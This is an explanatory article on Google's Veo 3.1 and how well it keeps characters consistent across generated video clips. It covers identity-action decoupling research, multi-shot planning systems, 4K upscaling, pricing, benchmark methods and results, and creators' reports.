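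*Customizing Video Portraits via Identity-Action Decoupling* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the face embedding, which should contain only identity but also carries the expression and pose in the picture. If the grandmother looks serious in the reference image, the embedding steers the model toward a serious face even when the prompt describes her laughing.

Their system divides the embedding into two parts, one for identity and one for facial action. An extra term in the training loss keeps the parts separate:

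L = average of ⟨a, b⟩²

Here a and b are the identity and action vectors, scaled to length 1, and ⟨a, b⟩ is their dot product, which is zero when they are at right angles. The average covers all pairs of vectors in a batch of training examples. A second term pulls the action part towards the text of its own prompt and away from other prompts.

Each term needs the other. Two vectors can be at right angles without one representing identity and the other expression, so the link to the prompt probably gives the action part its meaning. The results fit this explanation. With neither term, the system scored 0.50 for face similarity and 23.7 for matching the prompt. The first term alone gave 0.56 and 25.3, and the second alone gave 0.52 and 25.6. With both, the scores rose to 0.67 and 28.8.

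So a system can improve on both counts at once. But the evidence for livelier faces is weaker than these numbers suggest, because the prompt score covers the whole picture and doesn't measure how much a face moves. Lin and colleagues rely on example clips to show facial movement. They also list extreme poses, long videos and scenes with several people as unsolved.

*BEACON* (2026) separates the two in another way, by taking identity from a picture and expression from a video, which may show someone else. At first the system mostly copied the video, including the performer's face. Similarity to the person in the picture was only 0.10, against 0.67 for the performer. As with pasting, the remedy was to train on artificial examples in which the two people differed. Similarity to the picture then rose to 0.69 and similarity to the performer fell to 0.25, though some of the performer's face still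 showed.

In January, Google promised livelier clips and more consistent characters. This research shows that the two can be achieved together, but not that Google has done so. If Veo also copies the expression in a reference image, a neutral face is the safest choice for a character who has to laugh in one scene and cry in the next.

### Why separate clips disagree

Even a model that follows every reference image perfectly can make clips that don't match. The images don't show every detail, such as the back of a cardigan or the far wall of a kitchen. Each clip starts from different random noise, so the model can fill in the missing details differently.

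Suppose the reference images don't show whether the cardigan has a pocket, and the model is equally likely to add one or leave it out in each clip. The chance that all eight clips of a one-minute film agree on this one detail is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128.

Starting each clip from the last frame of the previous one helps preserve only what that frame shows. Do, Song and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A²RD*, a Google project built on Veo 3.1. They compared several ways of making longer videos, all with that model, and scored how consistent the characters were from shot to shot, with higher scores meaning greater consistency.

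| Method | 1 minute, one continuous scene | 3 minutes, many scenes | 5 minutes, many scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each clip from its text alone | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Each clip continues from the last frame | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| VideoMemory, which stores pictures of characters and objects | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| A²RD | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The last-frame method does much worse in stories with many scenes. Characters and places in those stories disappear for at least ten clips before they return, so the last frame often doesn't contain them. The clips in the first row had no reference images, so that row isn't a test of Ingredients to Video.

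A²RD adds steps around Veo without changing the model. Before making any clips, it creates reference pictures of the characters and places. It keeps a record of each finished clip that includes the video, its first and last frames, and a written description of how everything looks. For each new clip, a language model finds the relevant earlier scenes, and an image model draws a new opening or closing frame where the story needs one. The language model checks the result against the record and triggers corrections. This can require generating six videos per clip, or 48 for the one-minute film.

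Some of A²RD's gain comes from having more clips to choose from. When Do and colleagues let VideoMemory choose from as many attempts as A²RD, its average consistency on the one-minute videos rose from 0.65 to 0.71, closing nearly half of the gap to A²RD's 0.78. Seven human raters also preferred A²RD, but by less than the automatic scores suggest. They gave its characters 4.89 out of 5 for consistency, against 4.40 for VideoMemory's.

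### Planning several scenes together

A storyboard lets a system settle the details before it makes any video. *Co-Director* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026), another Google project that uses Veo 3.1, first generates an opening picture for every shot of a short advert. A language model compares these pictures and has the image model redraw the ones that don't match. Without this step, the score for keeping products and logos accurate fell from 79.8 to 70.0 out of 100. The test used 12-second adverts and didn't score characters separately, so it is weak evidence that the method would keep a grandmother looking the same in a longer story.

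*CANVAS* (2026) adds a running record of the story's world, including which objects have moved. It improved character consistency by 9.6% and background consistency by 21.6% over the best earlier method. Google Research's September 2026 post *Automating coherent long-form video generation* presents Co-Director and links to CANVAS and A²RD as related work.

*GroundShot* (2026) can generate shots out of story order. If the clearest view of the grandmother comes in the fifth shot, such a system can generate that shot first and use it as a reference for the others.

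Even with a storyboard, the video model still generates each clip separately. Some systems instead generate several shots at once, so that attention can connect the kitchen in one shot with the kitchen in another. *CaT-Movie* (2026) notes that unrestricted attention between shots also lets content leak from one to another and weakens the cuts. Newer designs share only a short summary of each shot with the others, such as its first frame.

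A model can generate only a limited amount of video at once, so long stories usually require some kind of memory. According to *Memento* (2026), systems that compress earlier shots or keep only selected frames may dilute or overwrite the details that identify a character. *Memento* therefore trains its model to reconstruct the character from memory as well as to generate the next shot, which penalises the model for losing those details.

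*REEL* (2026) trains a separate model to manage the memory. This model chooses reference images for each shot, creates missing ones and updates the collection as the story goes on. Because it only controls what goes into the video model, it also works with video models whose internals aren't public. Compared with using no memory, it improved consistency between shots by 15.1% with one video model and 20.7% with another.

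A Veo user can do a simple version of this by hand. If the first good clip shows the back of the grandmother's cardigan, the user can add a still from that clip as a reference image in later requests, so the model no longer has to guess about the pocket.

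## What do the 1080p and 4K options add?

The 1080p and 4K options add pixels, which can give sharper edges and finer texture on a large screen. They don't make a character more consistent, because Google very probably produces both sizes by enlarging a clip Veo has already made at 720p.

The January update improved 1080p and added 4K. Google had already brought 1080p to the Gemini API with Veo 3, and an early Google help page for Flow offered to upscale clips to that size. Fortune (2024) had reported that Veo 2 could make videos at up to 4K, although the Gemini API guide lists only 720p for that model.

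### Counting the pixels

| Size | Standard frame | Pixels per frame | Compared with 720p | Pixels in an 8-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720p | 1280 × 720 | 921,600 | 1 | 177 million |
| 1080p | 1920 × 1080 | 2,073,600 | 2.25 times | 398 million |
| 4K | 3840 × 2160 | 8,294,400 | 9 times | 1.59 billion |

Going from 720p to 4K turns each pixel into a block of three by three. Suppose the original pixel is the average of the nine that should replace it:

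y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₉) / 9

The upscaler is given y and has to find the nine values of x. One equation can't determine nine unknowns, so eight ninths of the detail at 4K is estimated. At 1080p, the share is five ninths.

A pixel of the grandmother's cardigan might have a brightness of 120, on a scale from 0 to 255. The nine pixels that replace it in the larger picture could all be 120, which is flat wool, or they could form three columns of 60, 120 and 180, which is the edge of a knitted ridge. Both patterns average 120, so the small picture is the same in either case.

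A model that generates video at full resolution also makes up the fine detail, but it generates that detail along with the rest of the scene, guided by the prompt and the reference images. This takes far more computation, because in a transformer that compares every token with every other, nine times as many tokens means 81 times as many comparisons. Upscaling a smaller clip avoids most of that computation.

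### Does Veo generate 4K directly?

Google's descriptions of how Veo 3.1 produces 1080p and 4K video differ. Wong called the process "state-of-the-art upscaling", and Fortin wrote of "enhancement techniques". But according to Google's API guide, Veo 3.1 can "directly generate" 720p, 1080p or 4K videos.

Ars Technica's *Google's updated Veo model can make vertical videos from reference images* reported in January that Veo creates all video at 720p and that neither 1080p nor 4K is native. The article cites a Google representative on where upscaling is available, but doesn't explicitly attribute the claim about native resolution to them.

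Prices also suggest that the models share an upscaling step for 4K. In the Gemini API, 4K costs 20 cents a second more than 720p with both Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast, although Fast's 720p price is only a quarter as high. The technology site tbreak lists prices with the same gap for Gemini Omni 1.1, a different model with upscaled 4K. If each model generated its own 4K, the extra cost would probably depend on the model. The pattern isn't perfect, since silent 4K clips from Fast cost only 17 cents a second more on Google Cloud.

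The guide is also inconsistent about resolution elsewhere. One table lists 4K for Veo 3, while another lists a maximum of 1080p for the same model. "Directly" may just mean that a developer gets a 4K file from one request, which is true however Google makes the file.

4K video from Veo 3.1 is most likely upscaled 720p. Google could be upscaling it during generation, before the clip becomes ordinary video, and has published nothing that rules this out.

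### How a video upscaler fills in detail

Developers usually train an upscaler by shrinking sharp videos, often adding blur and compression artifacts too. The network receives the degraded copy and learns to reproduce the original.

An upscaler trained only to minimise the squared error in each pixel produces soft pictures because, like a single denoising step, it averages the possible answers. If the ridge in the cardigan is equally likely to brighten from left to right (60, 120, 180) or from right to left (180, 120, 60), all three pixels come out at 120 and the wool looks flat. Many newer upscalers use a generative method, such as the diffusion process that Veo uses, to generate one plausible answer instead. The picture looks sharper, but the ridge may brighten in the wrong direction.

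Upscaling video can also cause flicker. An upscaler that processes each of the 192 frames separately may put the ridge in a slightly different place each time, making the cardigan seem to shimmer. Video upscalers therefore look at several frames together. Some estimate how each part of the picture moved, shift the previous result to match and use it as a guide for the next frame. Others use attention to connect the same patch of wool across frames. For longer clips, they can work through overlapping groups of frames, so details added in one group carry over to the next.

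With camera footage, an upscaler can also get real detail from neighbouring frames, because a small movement makes the camera record the same wool at slightly different points. A generated clip doesn't record a real cardigan, so its frames may show the wool inconsistently, and comparing them probably helps an upscaler less.

Neither Wong nor Fortin explains which method Google uses.

### What it can't repair

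Upscaling works best on things with a predictable structure. The edge of a kettle, a strand of hair or the weave of a coat can look better, and few viewers will mind if the threads are slightly out of place.

Upscaling doesn't correct mistakes in the character or setting. If a button that should be brown is green in the 720p clip, it will still be green in the 4K clip, only sharper. A nose that changes shape halfway through or a kitchen window on the wrong side will also remain.

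Upscaling is riskiest for small faces. In a wide shot of the bus stop, the grandmother's face might be 40 pixels high at 720p, with an eye 8 pixels wide and a glasses rim 1 pixel thick. At 4K these become 120, 24 and 3 pixels. The upscaler has to fill in details such as the folds of her eyelids and the exact shape of the rim, and it can produce a plausible face that looks a little less like her. It may also fill them in differently in the next clip, which would add to the drift between clips. Neither January announcement mentions using the reference images to guide the upscaling.

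Small errors matter more in lettering than in skin. If the digits on the bus are 7 pixels high, a blurred 3 and a blurred 8 look much alike, and the upscaler may turn one into a crisp version of the other. A company's logo can go wrong in the same way. When its exact shape matters, adding the real logo in an editing program after upscaling is safer.

### Where the larger sizes are available

Google offers 1080p and 4K only in Flow, the Gemini API and Vertex AI. Videos in the Gemini app are always 720p, according to Ars Technica.

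In the Gemini API, 1080p and 4K require 8-second clips, but Ingredients to Video already requires that length at every resolution. Higher resolutions take longer to generate, according to the guide, which doesn't list times for each one. Extended videos stay at 720p, so someone who builds a long scene by extension can't get it in 4K from the same request.

A separate upscaler may help with that. *Introducing Veo 3.1 Lite and a new Veo upscaling capability* (Gupta, 2026) announced the tool for existing videos, including camera footage and clips from other companies' models. It was in private preview in April, so only selected customers could use it. Google Cloud's *VideoGenerationModelParams* now lists upscaling as a separate task, but Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* doesn't list a price for it.

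In Flow, upscaling is a separate step after generation. Under Google's credit rules, paying subscribers can upscale to 1080p at no extra cost. Only subscribers to Ultra, the most expensive plan, can upscale to 4K, for 50 credits a clip. Google scheduled Veo 3.1 Fast and Veo 3.1 Quality to retire from Flow on 5 December 2026, but is keeping Veo 3.1 Lite, which makes 720p clips.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether Veo 3.1 Fast offers 4K. The Gemini API guide lists 4K for Fast, and the API's price list includes a price for it. Google Cloud's price list does too, but its model page lists resolutions only up to 1080p.

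Veo 3.1 Fast almost certainly offers 4K in the Gemini API, and probably does on Google Cloud too. Google is unlikely to list a price for an option that doesn't exist, and its Cloud documents have left out 4K before. Their list of request settings includes only 720p and 1080p, even though the standard model offers 4K. A Cloud customer can check by requesting a 4K video, and Google Cloud doesn't charge for requests it rejects.

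### What a one-minute film costs

A one-minute film needs eight clips, and few people will keep the first take of each. With three takes per shot, the user pays for

8 shots × 3 takes × 8 seconds = 192 seconds.

The table uses the prices in the Gemini API list from Google, which include sound.

| Model and size | Price per second | One clip | One-minute film, three takes per shot |
|---|---|---|---|
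| Veo 3.1, 720p or 1080p | $0.40 | $3.20 | $76.80 |
| Veo 3.1, 4K | $0.60 | $4.80 | $115.20 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, 720p | $0.10 | $0.80 | $19.20 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, 1080p | $0.12 | $0.96 | $23.04 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, 4K | $0.30 | $2.40 | $57.60 |

The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cuts video generation costs by more than half* reported that the price of Veo 3.1 Fast would fall on 7 April 2026, from $0.15 to $0.10 at 720p and from $0.35 to $0.30 at 4K.

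With the standard model, 1080p costs the same as 720p, and the only drawback is a longer wait. The 4K option adds $38.40 to the cost of the film, including $25.60 for the sixteen takes that the user discards. Drafting at 720p and regenerating the best takes at 4K doesn't solve this problem, because the same request can produce a different clip.

Flow's approach is better here because the user picks the good takes before upscaling them. At the rates listed before the retirement date, 24 takes with Veo 3.1 Quality cost 2,400 credits, and upscaling the chosen eight to 4K cost another 400. The $100 Ultra plan includes 10,000 extra credits a month.

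Google Cloud charges the same as the Gemini API for clips with sound, but it also sells silent clips. These cost $0.20 a second at 720p or 1080p with the standard model, so a filmmaker who plans to replace the soundtrack can make the 1080p film for $38.40.

### Is it professional quality?

Wong promised "broadcast-ready resolution", and Fortin described the 4K videos as suitable for the big screen. Wong's claim is fair as a statement about frame size, since broadcasters use 1080p and 4K frames and Veo 3.1 can now supply both.

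Broadcasters' rules differ, but they usually cover more than frame size, including frame rate. Veo's clips run at 24 frames a second, but European television generally uses 25 or 50 and American television about 30 or 60. An editor can speed a clip up to 25, which shortens 8 seconds to 7.68 and slightly raises the pitch of voices unless the software corrects it. Reaching 30 requires repeating frames or generating new ones. Google Cloud has a frame-rate setting, but the Veo 3.1 model page lists only 24.

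Colour depth is harder to judge. Many broadcasters ask for 10 bits per colour, or 1,024 levels, while ordinary web video has 8 bits, or 256 levels. With fewer levels, a clear evening sky can break into visible bands, especially after an editor adjusts the colours. Google Cloud's specifications for Veo 3.1 list the file type as MP4 but don't give a colour depth or a bit rate (the amount of data per second of video). Editors can use FFmpeg to find both in a downloaded clip. More systems will accept an 8-bit clip after it is converted to 10 bits, but the conversion doesn't restore the missing levels.

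Google Cloud lets users choose between "optimized" compression, the default, and "lossless", which keeps everything the model produced. Lossless output is useful for editing because each round of ordinary compression removes some detail, but the files are large. An uncompressed 8-second clip at 1080p with 8-bit colour takes up about 1.2 GB, and lossless compression can reduce that only by a limited amount. The Gemini API guide doesn't list this choice.

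Editors also like 4K because they can crop it. A film shown at 1080p can use any quarter of a 4K frame, which turns a wide shot into a closer one without enlarging the image. With a real 4K camera, that quarter holds 2,073,600 recorded pixels. If Veo's 4K starts from 720p, the same quarter comes from 640 by 360, or 230,400 pixels. It is better to generate a close-up of the grandmother than to crop one from a wide shot.

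## What do measurements show about character consistency?

The published tests don't show whether the January update made characters more consistent. Google's own test of Ingredients to Video dates from October 2025 and a rival's from December 2025, both before the update. An independent benchmark from August 2026 ranked Veo 3.1 fifth of eleven models at making video from reference images, but it probably used a later version of Veo 3.1. None of the three tests compares Veo 3.1 with an earlier version of itself.

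### Google's human preference test

Google DeepMind asked people to compare videos side by side, one from Veo 3.1 and one from another leading model. The test had 364 examples, each with a prompt and one to three reference images. Each model made one 1280 by 720 pixel video per example. Veo's clips lasted 8 seconds and the other models' clips lasted 10, and the raters saw every clip in full. They watched without sound, except when judging overall preference against a model that could also generate sound.

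Google reports "leading results" for Ingredients to Video in overall preference and visual quality. It doesn't claim a lead in prompt alignment, which is how well a video follows the prompt. It does claim that lead for two other Veo features, which it tested on far fewer examples.

| Veo feature | Examples | Margin of error near 50% | Leads that Google claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients to Video | 364 | 5.1 points | Overall preference, visual quality |
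| Object Insertion (adds an object to a video) | 124 | 8.8 points | Overall preference, visual quality |
| First and Last Frame | 106 | 9.5 points | Overall preference, visual quality, prompt alignment |
| Scene Extension | 80 | 11.0 points | Overall preference, visual quality, prompt alignment |

Prompt alignment matters a lot with reference images, because the prompt moves the grandmother from her kitchen to the bus stop. A clip that keeps her face but leaves her in the kitchen may look lovely and still be useless for the film. Google may have had no lead in prompt alignment to report, or one too small to be sure of.

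The test also has no separate score for identity. A rater could prefer a Veo clip for its light and movement even though the grandmother's nose is wrong, and that vote would count towards Veo's overall lead. The rival clips were two seconds longer, which makes the result harder to interpret because faces had more time to drift but raters had more action to enjoy.

The margins in the table come from the usual formula for a share of votes:

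margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share and n is the number of votes. With one vote per example and a share near 50%, the margin of error for Ingredients to Video is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 364), or about 5 points. If Veo won 55% of the votes, the true share could plausibly be from 50% to 60%. A test of this size would fail to detect a real 55% preference about half the time.

Google's footnote doesn't give the number of raters or votes. Several votes per example would even out differences in taste, but each example has only one video per model, and a second video from the same request might get a different result.

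In April, Google DeepMind (2026) published exact win rates for a related model, Veo 3.1 Lite. Its overall win rate was 54.6% on 1,000 text prompts and 47.2% on 646 prompts with a starting image. By the same formula, the first result is a real lead and the second could be a tie.

### A rival's test

Kuaishou, the Chinese maker of the Kling video models, got a very different result when it launched Kling Video O1 in December 2025. Professionals compared pairs of videos made from reference images without knowing which model made each one. Kling won 62% of the comparisons, tied 32% and lost 6%, according to The Decoder's *Kling's Video O1 launches as the first all-in-one video model*.

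The company advertised this as a "win ratio" of 247%, which counts ties on both sides:

(62 + 32) / (6 + 32) = 2.47

Excluding ties, Kling won about ten comparisons for each one it lost. But Kling AI's press release says the opponent was Veo 3.1 Fast, the cheaper version of the model. The chart that The Decoder reproduced does not include this detail. Google and Kuaishou each chose the inputs for a test of their own product, and Google ran its test before Video O1 came out, so both results could be accurate. Both tests predate the January update.

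### How software scores a face

Automatic tests usually compare face embeddings, the lists of numbers that a face-recognition network produces. The software makes one embedding from the reference image and another from a frame of the video, then calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top part multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The length of a, written ‖a‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

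Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the grandmother's reference image gives (2, 1, 2) and a frame of the video gives (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Both lengths are 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. In a later frame her face has changed and the embedding is (2, −1, 0). The sum is then 3, the lengths are 3 and 2.24, and the similarity falls to 0.45.

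*HOMIE* (2026), a system for personalised videos of people and objects, takes 16 evenly spaced frames from each video and averages their face scores. This average can hide drift. If all 16 frames score 0.64, the grandmother looks slightly off but steady. If 14 frames score 0.70 and two score 0.20, the average is also 0.64, but her face looks badly wrong for about a second of an 8-second clip. The lowest frame score would show the difference.

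Scoring parts of a video separately shows whether the subject looks less like the reference images towards the end. *Custom Forcing* (2026) divides 31-second videos into three parts and compares each part with the reference images.

For clothes and objects, researchers often use DINO, a general image network, instead of the face network. Comparing whole frames also compares the backgrounds, so the grandmother's score could fall just because she left the kitchen. *OpenS2V-Nexus* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by finding the subject in each frame and cropping the picture before comparing it. The method skips frames where the software detects the subject with low confidence. This could inflate the score of a model whose characters drift, since the skipped frames may be the ones where a character has changed most.

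A single score can obscure small details. *OmniVBench* (2026) has separate criteria for the subject's identity, its materials and colours, and its individual parts, so the grandmother's face, green cardigan and odd brown button would each fall under a different criterion. *HOMIE* also uses a language model to read lettering in the video and compares its reading with the correct text letter by letter.

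Software measures prompt agreement in a similar way. The CLIP network turns the frames and the prompt into lists of numbers, and the software calculates their cosine similarity. CLIP can process only 77 tokens, so it would cut off the end of Google's hundred-word lagoon prompt. Yuan and colleagues point out this limit and use a newer network that accepts longer text.

### How a pasted face can score well

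Suppose a user asks for a clip in which the grandmother laughs and turns towards the bus. One model pastes in the face from the reference image and never moves it, so every frame gives (2, 1, 2) and scores 1.00. Another model makes her laugh and turn, and three sampled frames score 1.00, 0.89 and 0.89, an average of 0.93. The first clip gets the higher identity score, although the second is the one the user wanted.

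A check for stability from frame to frame has the same weakness, because a face that doesn't move would score highly. The prompt score might not reflect the problem either, since the clip still shows an elderly woman at a bus stop.

One remedy is to report stability together with the amount of motion, as *Custom Forcing* does. This works less well if the motion score covers the whole picture, because a passing bus could raise the score even when the face is frozen. *Aura* instead has a language model give each subject two scores, one for identity and one for looking like an unnatural copy of the reference.

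Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRef-Compass*, combine the two in one number:

final score = similarity × paste factor

The similarity score is multiplied by a paste factor, which runs from 0 for an obvious paste to 1 for a subject that fits naturally into the scene. In a made-up example, a pasted face with a similarity of 0.95 and a factor of 0.4 scores 0.38, while a natural-looking face with a similarity of 0.70 and a factor of 0.95 scores 0.67. In the tests, this correction moved SkyReels-V3, an open model that sometimes copied a reference image straight into the video, from fifth to last of eight.

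### Independent benchmarks

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VideoArgus*, included Veo 3.1's reference mode in a benchmark with 205 sets of prompts and subject images. For each set, a language model wrote a checklist before any scoring began, so every model faced the same requirements. A second language model scored each item from 0 to 10, with help from tools that track objects or compare images. The final score is the average of two numbers:

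S = ½ B + ½ min(B, κ)

B is the weighted average of the checklist scores, with important items counting more. κ is a cap that applies when a video fails an essential requirement. If a clip averages 8 but the wrong face triggers a cap of 4, its final score is 6.

The table gives the top six models for reference images, with their scores for other kinds of input where Zeng and colleagues tested them.

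| Model | From reference images | From a first frame | From text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 9.16 | 8.97 | 9.34 |
| Kling 3 Omni | 8.22 | 8.41 | 8.61 |
| OmniWeaving | 7.28 | 7.99 | 8.40 |
| SkyReels-V3 | 7.25 | – | – |
| Veo 3.1 | 6.97 | 8.36 | 8.66 |
| Phantom | 6.89 | – | – |

Veo 3.1 came second of eleven with text alone and third with a first frame, so its fifth place here suggests that reference images are a relative weakness. Its exact rank means less because the nearby scores are close. Veo is only 0.08 points ahead of Phantom, an open system from 2025, and 0.31 behind third place. It is more than two points behind Seedance.

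These scores cover everything on the checklist, including movement and picture quality, so it's unclear how much of Veo's deficit comes from faces. The benchmark's prompts may also have lowered Veo's scores, because they average only about 26 words and Veo relies on the description to match each reference image with the right person or object.

The automatic judge's rankings match people's only moderately. On a separate set of videos, 15 people scored six models' clips for each of 48 inputs with reference images. The correlation between their rankings and the automatic judge's averaged 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For the metrics from *OpenS2V-Nexus*, the correlation was 0.52.

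Zeng and colleagues don't say when they made the Veo clips. It was probably after 13 January, because the benchmark also includes models released later, such as OmniWeaving. But they list the model only as "Veo 3.1", and Google Cloud still offered a version dated November 2025 in 2026, so they may have used that older version. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how Veo 3.1 compares with its rivals than of what the update changed.

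Several other benchmarks for reference images don't help with Veo 3.1:

- OpenS2V-Eval, the benchmark in *OpenS2V-Nexus*, has 180 prompts with up to three reference images each. Yuan and colleagues tested 18 models on it in May 2025, five months before Veo 3.1 came out. Researchers still use it to compare newer systems, and *RefAlign* (2026) reported a record total of 60.42% in March 2026.
- ByteDance's report on its own model, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), names Kling 3 Omni, Kling O1 and Vidu Q2 Pro as the rivals it beat with reference material, but not Veo.
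- Zhang and colleagues scored eight models in July 2026, including Gemini Omni but not Veo.

Zhang and colleagues also report that Veo kept identity less well for several Asian faces among their reference images, and that Gemini Omni did better with the same faces. This is weak evidence, because they give no numbers and no version of Veo, and several of them work for Kling. But it fits a more general problem that Yuan and colleagues describe, in which models trained only on Western people usually do worse with Asian people. Anyone planning a film would benefit from trying a few clips with the actual characters first.

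Some identity scores for Veo come from tests that start from a first frame, a different task from Ingredients to Video. In *OmniHuman* (2026), Veo scored 0.675 for identity, below Kling 2.6 at 0.724 and Wan 2.5 at 0.802. The model is Veo 3.1 in the paper's text but Veo 3 in its table. Whichever version was tested, the score is weak evidence of how well Ingredients to Video keeps characters consistent.

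### Why small gains matter over eight clips

A one-minute film needs eight clips, and one bad face can spoil it. Suppose a character looks acceptable in 90% of clips and each clip is independent of the others. The chance that all eight are acceptable is

0.90⁸ = 0.43, or 43%.

If the rate for a single clip rises to 95%, the chance for the film rises to 66%. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has published such figures for Veo.

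| Acceptable clips | All eight acceptable on the first try | Average requests needed for eight good clips |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 10.0 |
| 90% | 43% | 8.9 |
| 95% | 66% | 8.4 |
| 99% | 92% | 8.1 |

The last column shows that a user who can spot and remake a bad clip needs only about half a request less per film at 95% than at 90%, which saves roughly $1.50 at the standard Gemini API price of $3.20 a clip. The gain matters more to someone who makes hundreds of films automatically, with nobody checking each clip.

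Real clips probably aren't independent, because some characters are harder than others. Suppose half of all characters come out right in every clip and the other half in 80% of clips. The average is still 90%, but users with difficult characters would get eight good clips in only about 17% of their films, compared with 100% for everyone else. Overall, about 58% of films would have eight good clips.

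"Acceptable" here means that a clip matches the reference image well enough, but clips that each match the reference may not match one another. Two faces that each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the reference could have a similarity of only 0.28 to each other if they differ from it in opposite ways. A test of a whole film therefore also has to compare the clips with one another.

### A test of the January update

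Isolating the update's effect would require running the October and January versions on the same inputs. Probably only Google can still do that, if it kept the October version. The Gemini API used one name for both versions, and Google Cloud scheduled its October previews for removal in April.

The number of clips needed for a test depends on the size of the change the tester wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 90% to 95% acceptable clips, the tester needs about 430 independent clips from each version. Sixty characters with eight scenes each would give 480 clips and cost $1,536 per version at the Gemini API price. Clips of the same character aren't fully independent, so the test might need more characters, and a small trial run could show how many.

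Both versions should get the same reference images and final prompts, so that changes to Google Cloud's prompt rewriter can't affect the result. Half of the characters should have only one reference image, a front view, because a model has to generate the most detail missing from the reference when a character turns away from the camera.

The tester should then measure four things:

1. **Drift within a clip:** the face's similarity to the reference in each third of the clip, and in the worst frame.
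2. **Consistency between clips:** the similarity of the faces in a character's eight clips to one another.
3. **Facial movement:** how much the expression changes, so that a model can't gain on identity by keeping faces still.
4. **Pasting:** how naturally the character fits the new pose, light and place.

Human raters should also see the reference image and one clip from each version, with the clips unlabeled and in random order, and say which character looks more like the image. A separate question should ask which clip is livelier, because Google made claims about both likeness and liveliness, and a single vote would mix them. Raters should also watch all eight scenes in a row and say whether the character looks like the same person throughout.

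Both versions get the same inputs, so the tester can compare them character by character, and an unusually difficult face counts equally against both. *RigidBench* (2026), a physics benchmark that includes Veo 3.1, uses this kind of pairing with 100 examples per model. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing examples at random and recalculating the result. In the character test, each draw should keep a character's eight clips together.

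A second batch from the October version would show how much the scores vary by chance. If the two October batches differ by three points, a three-point gain in January could also be due to chance.

Outsiders can only compare new clips with ones saved before 13 January, and people tend to keep their best takes and delete the rest. The saved October clips would then look better than typical October output, so the comparison could miss a real improvement in January. An archive is useful only if its owner kept every take, including failures such as a character's glasses changing shape.

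## What did creators and reviewers get from it?

With the October release, at least one filmmaker kept a cast recognisable through a whole short film, but only by preparing the reference images carefully and remaking shots. Other users got invented objects, voices that changed from clip to clip, and options that didn't work. Examples from after the January update are harder to learn from, because Google chose the best-known ones and the users who described their own results mostly weren't using plain Ingredients to Video.

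### A short film made with the October release

In *What?*, a December 2025 case study, Dumoulin described making a romantic comedy for an AI film festival about Frank, an ageing jogger who hides his hearing loss. The festival required films to run 7 to 10 minutes and accepted only video generated with Veo 3.1, so Dumoulin couldn't use another model for difficult shots. At 8 seconds a clip, a film of that length needs 53 to 75 clips, even if the editor uses every second.

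Dumoulin made a close-up and a full-body reference image for each character. The 22 scenes take place at different times, so most characters also needed several outfits. For props, Dumoulin found real objects online, such as a 1980s answering machine, and cleaned up the photographs or had Nano Banana redraw them.

A customised Gemini chatbot then wrote four versions of each prompt. Dumoulin tried these with either reference images or first and last frames, but doesn't say which method produced which shots in the finished film.

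According to Dumoulin, the two pictures kept the characters stable and were "surprisingly powerful". Most of the faults Dumoulin described concern sound. Veo often produced standard American or British speech when asked for a New York accent. Some takes had unwanted background music, and in one take Frank sang a line he was supposed to mumble, which Dumoulin liked and turned into a full song. The 8-second limit also made it hard to match eyelines and carry an emotion from one shot to the next.

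This is good evidence that the October release could support a story with recurring characters. Dumoulin doesn't give the number of takes, so it is hard to judge how reliably the release did this. Dumoulin also put the footage through a plugin that adds film grain and adjusts the colours, which can hide small differences between clips.

### What went wrong for other users

Dentus_Dentino, a user making videos for a dental clinic, had much less success. In *Veo 3.1 Consistency Help* in December 2025, the user wrote that Veo often invented dental tools and changed the shape of the teeth when the camera moved. In transitions from a "before" picture to an "after" picture, a random person or room sometimes appeared in the middle.

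Teeth are a hard test because a small change that nobody would notice in a comedy makes a medical video useless. But the reference images may not have caused the bad clips. The user described sending them together with first and last frames, which Veo doesn't support in a single request, so some clips may have used only the frames. Some may also have come from Veo 2, an older model, because the clinic's standing instructions told Gemini to plan for it whenever someone supplied before-and-after pictures.

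In *Google Veo 3.1*, ndurner, a developer who tried the model soon after its release, describes limits that Google hadn't made obvious. The voice changed between clips even with a fixed seed, and one clip out of four had background sounds that ndurner hadn't requested. When ndurner extended a talking clip in Google Cloud's studio, the studio used Veo 2, which has no sound, so the character's lips kept moving in silence. A button for composing a matching soundtrack did nothing.

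In *Not able to generate portrait orientation video with Veo3.1 model*, Piyush wanted a video of an object making a full turn and supplied pictures of its front and back, which had different designs. Piyush asked for vertical video, but every clip came out horizontal. The January update removed the restriction to horizontal output, so this is one of the few complaints it clearly resolved.

In *Images To Video*, a post on a Duke University site, Toback (2025) described making a series of stills with the same main character and animating them in Flow. The results were good but unexpectedly resembled stylised animation or rotoscoping, in which an artist traces over filmed movement.

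### Google's own demonstrations

PetaPixel published a still from Google's October demonstration that shows a blonde woman in a black top and beige skirt, with sunglasses on her head, standing in a hallway with gold trim and marble floors. A still can show that she fits into the hallway, but not whether her face stays the same when she turns.

The Halloween dog story on Google Cloud's forum, *A spooky day in the life*, is more useful because its author published the prompts. Each clip used one reference image of Remy the dog in costume on a white background and another of an empty room. In the first clip, Remy lifts a white mug in a café. In the second, he sits in a red beanbag and types on a laptop. In the third, he starts a treadmill and jogs while looking at the camera.

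Each costume and each room appears in only one clip, so the story can't show whether either would stay the same across clips. Only the dog appears in more than one, and a stranger is less likely than his owner to notice if his markings change.

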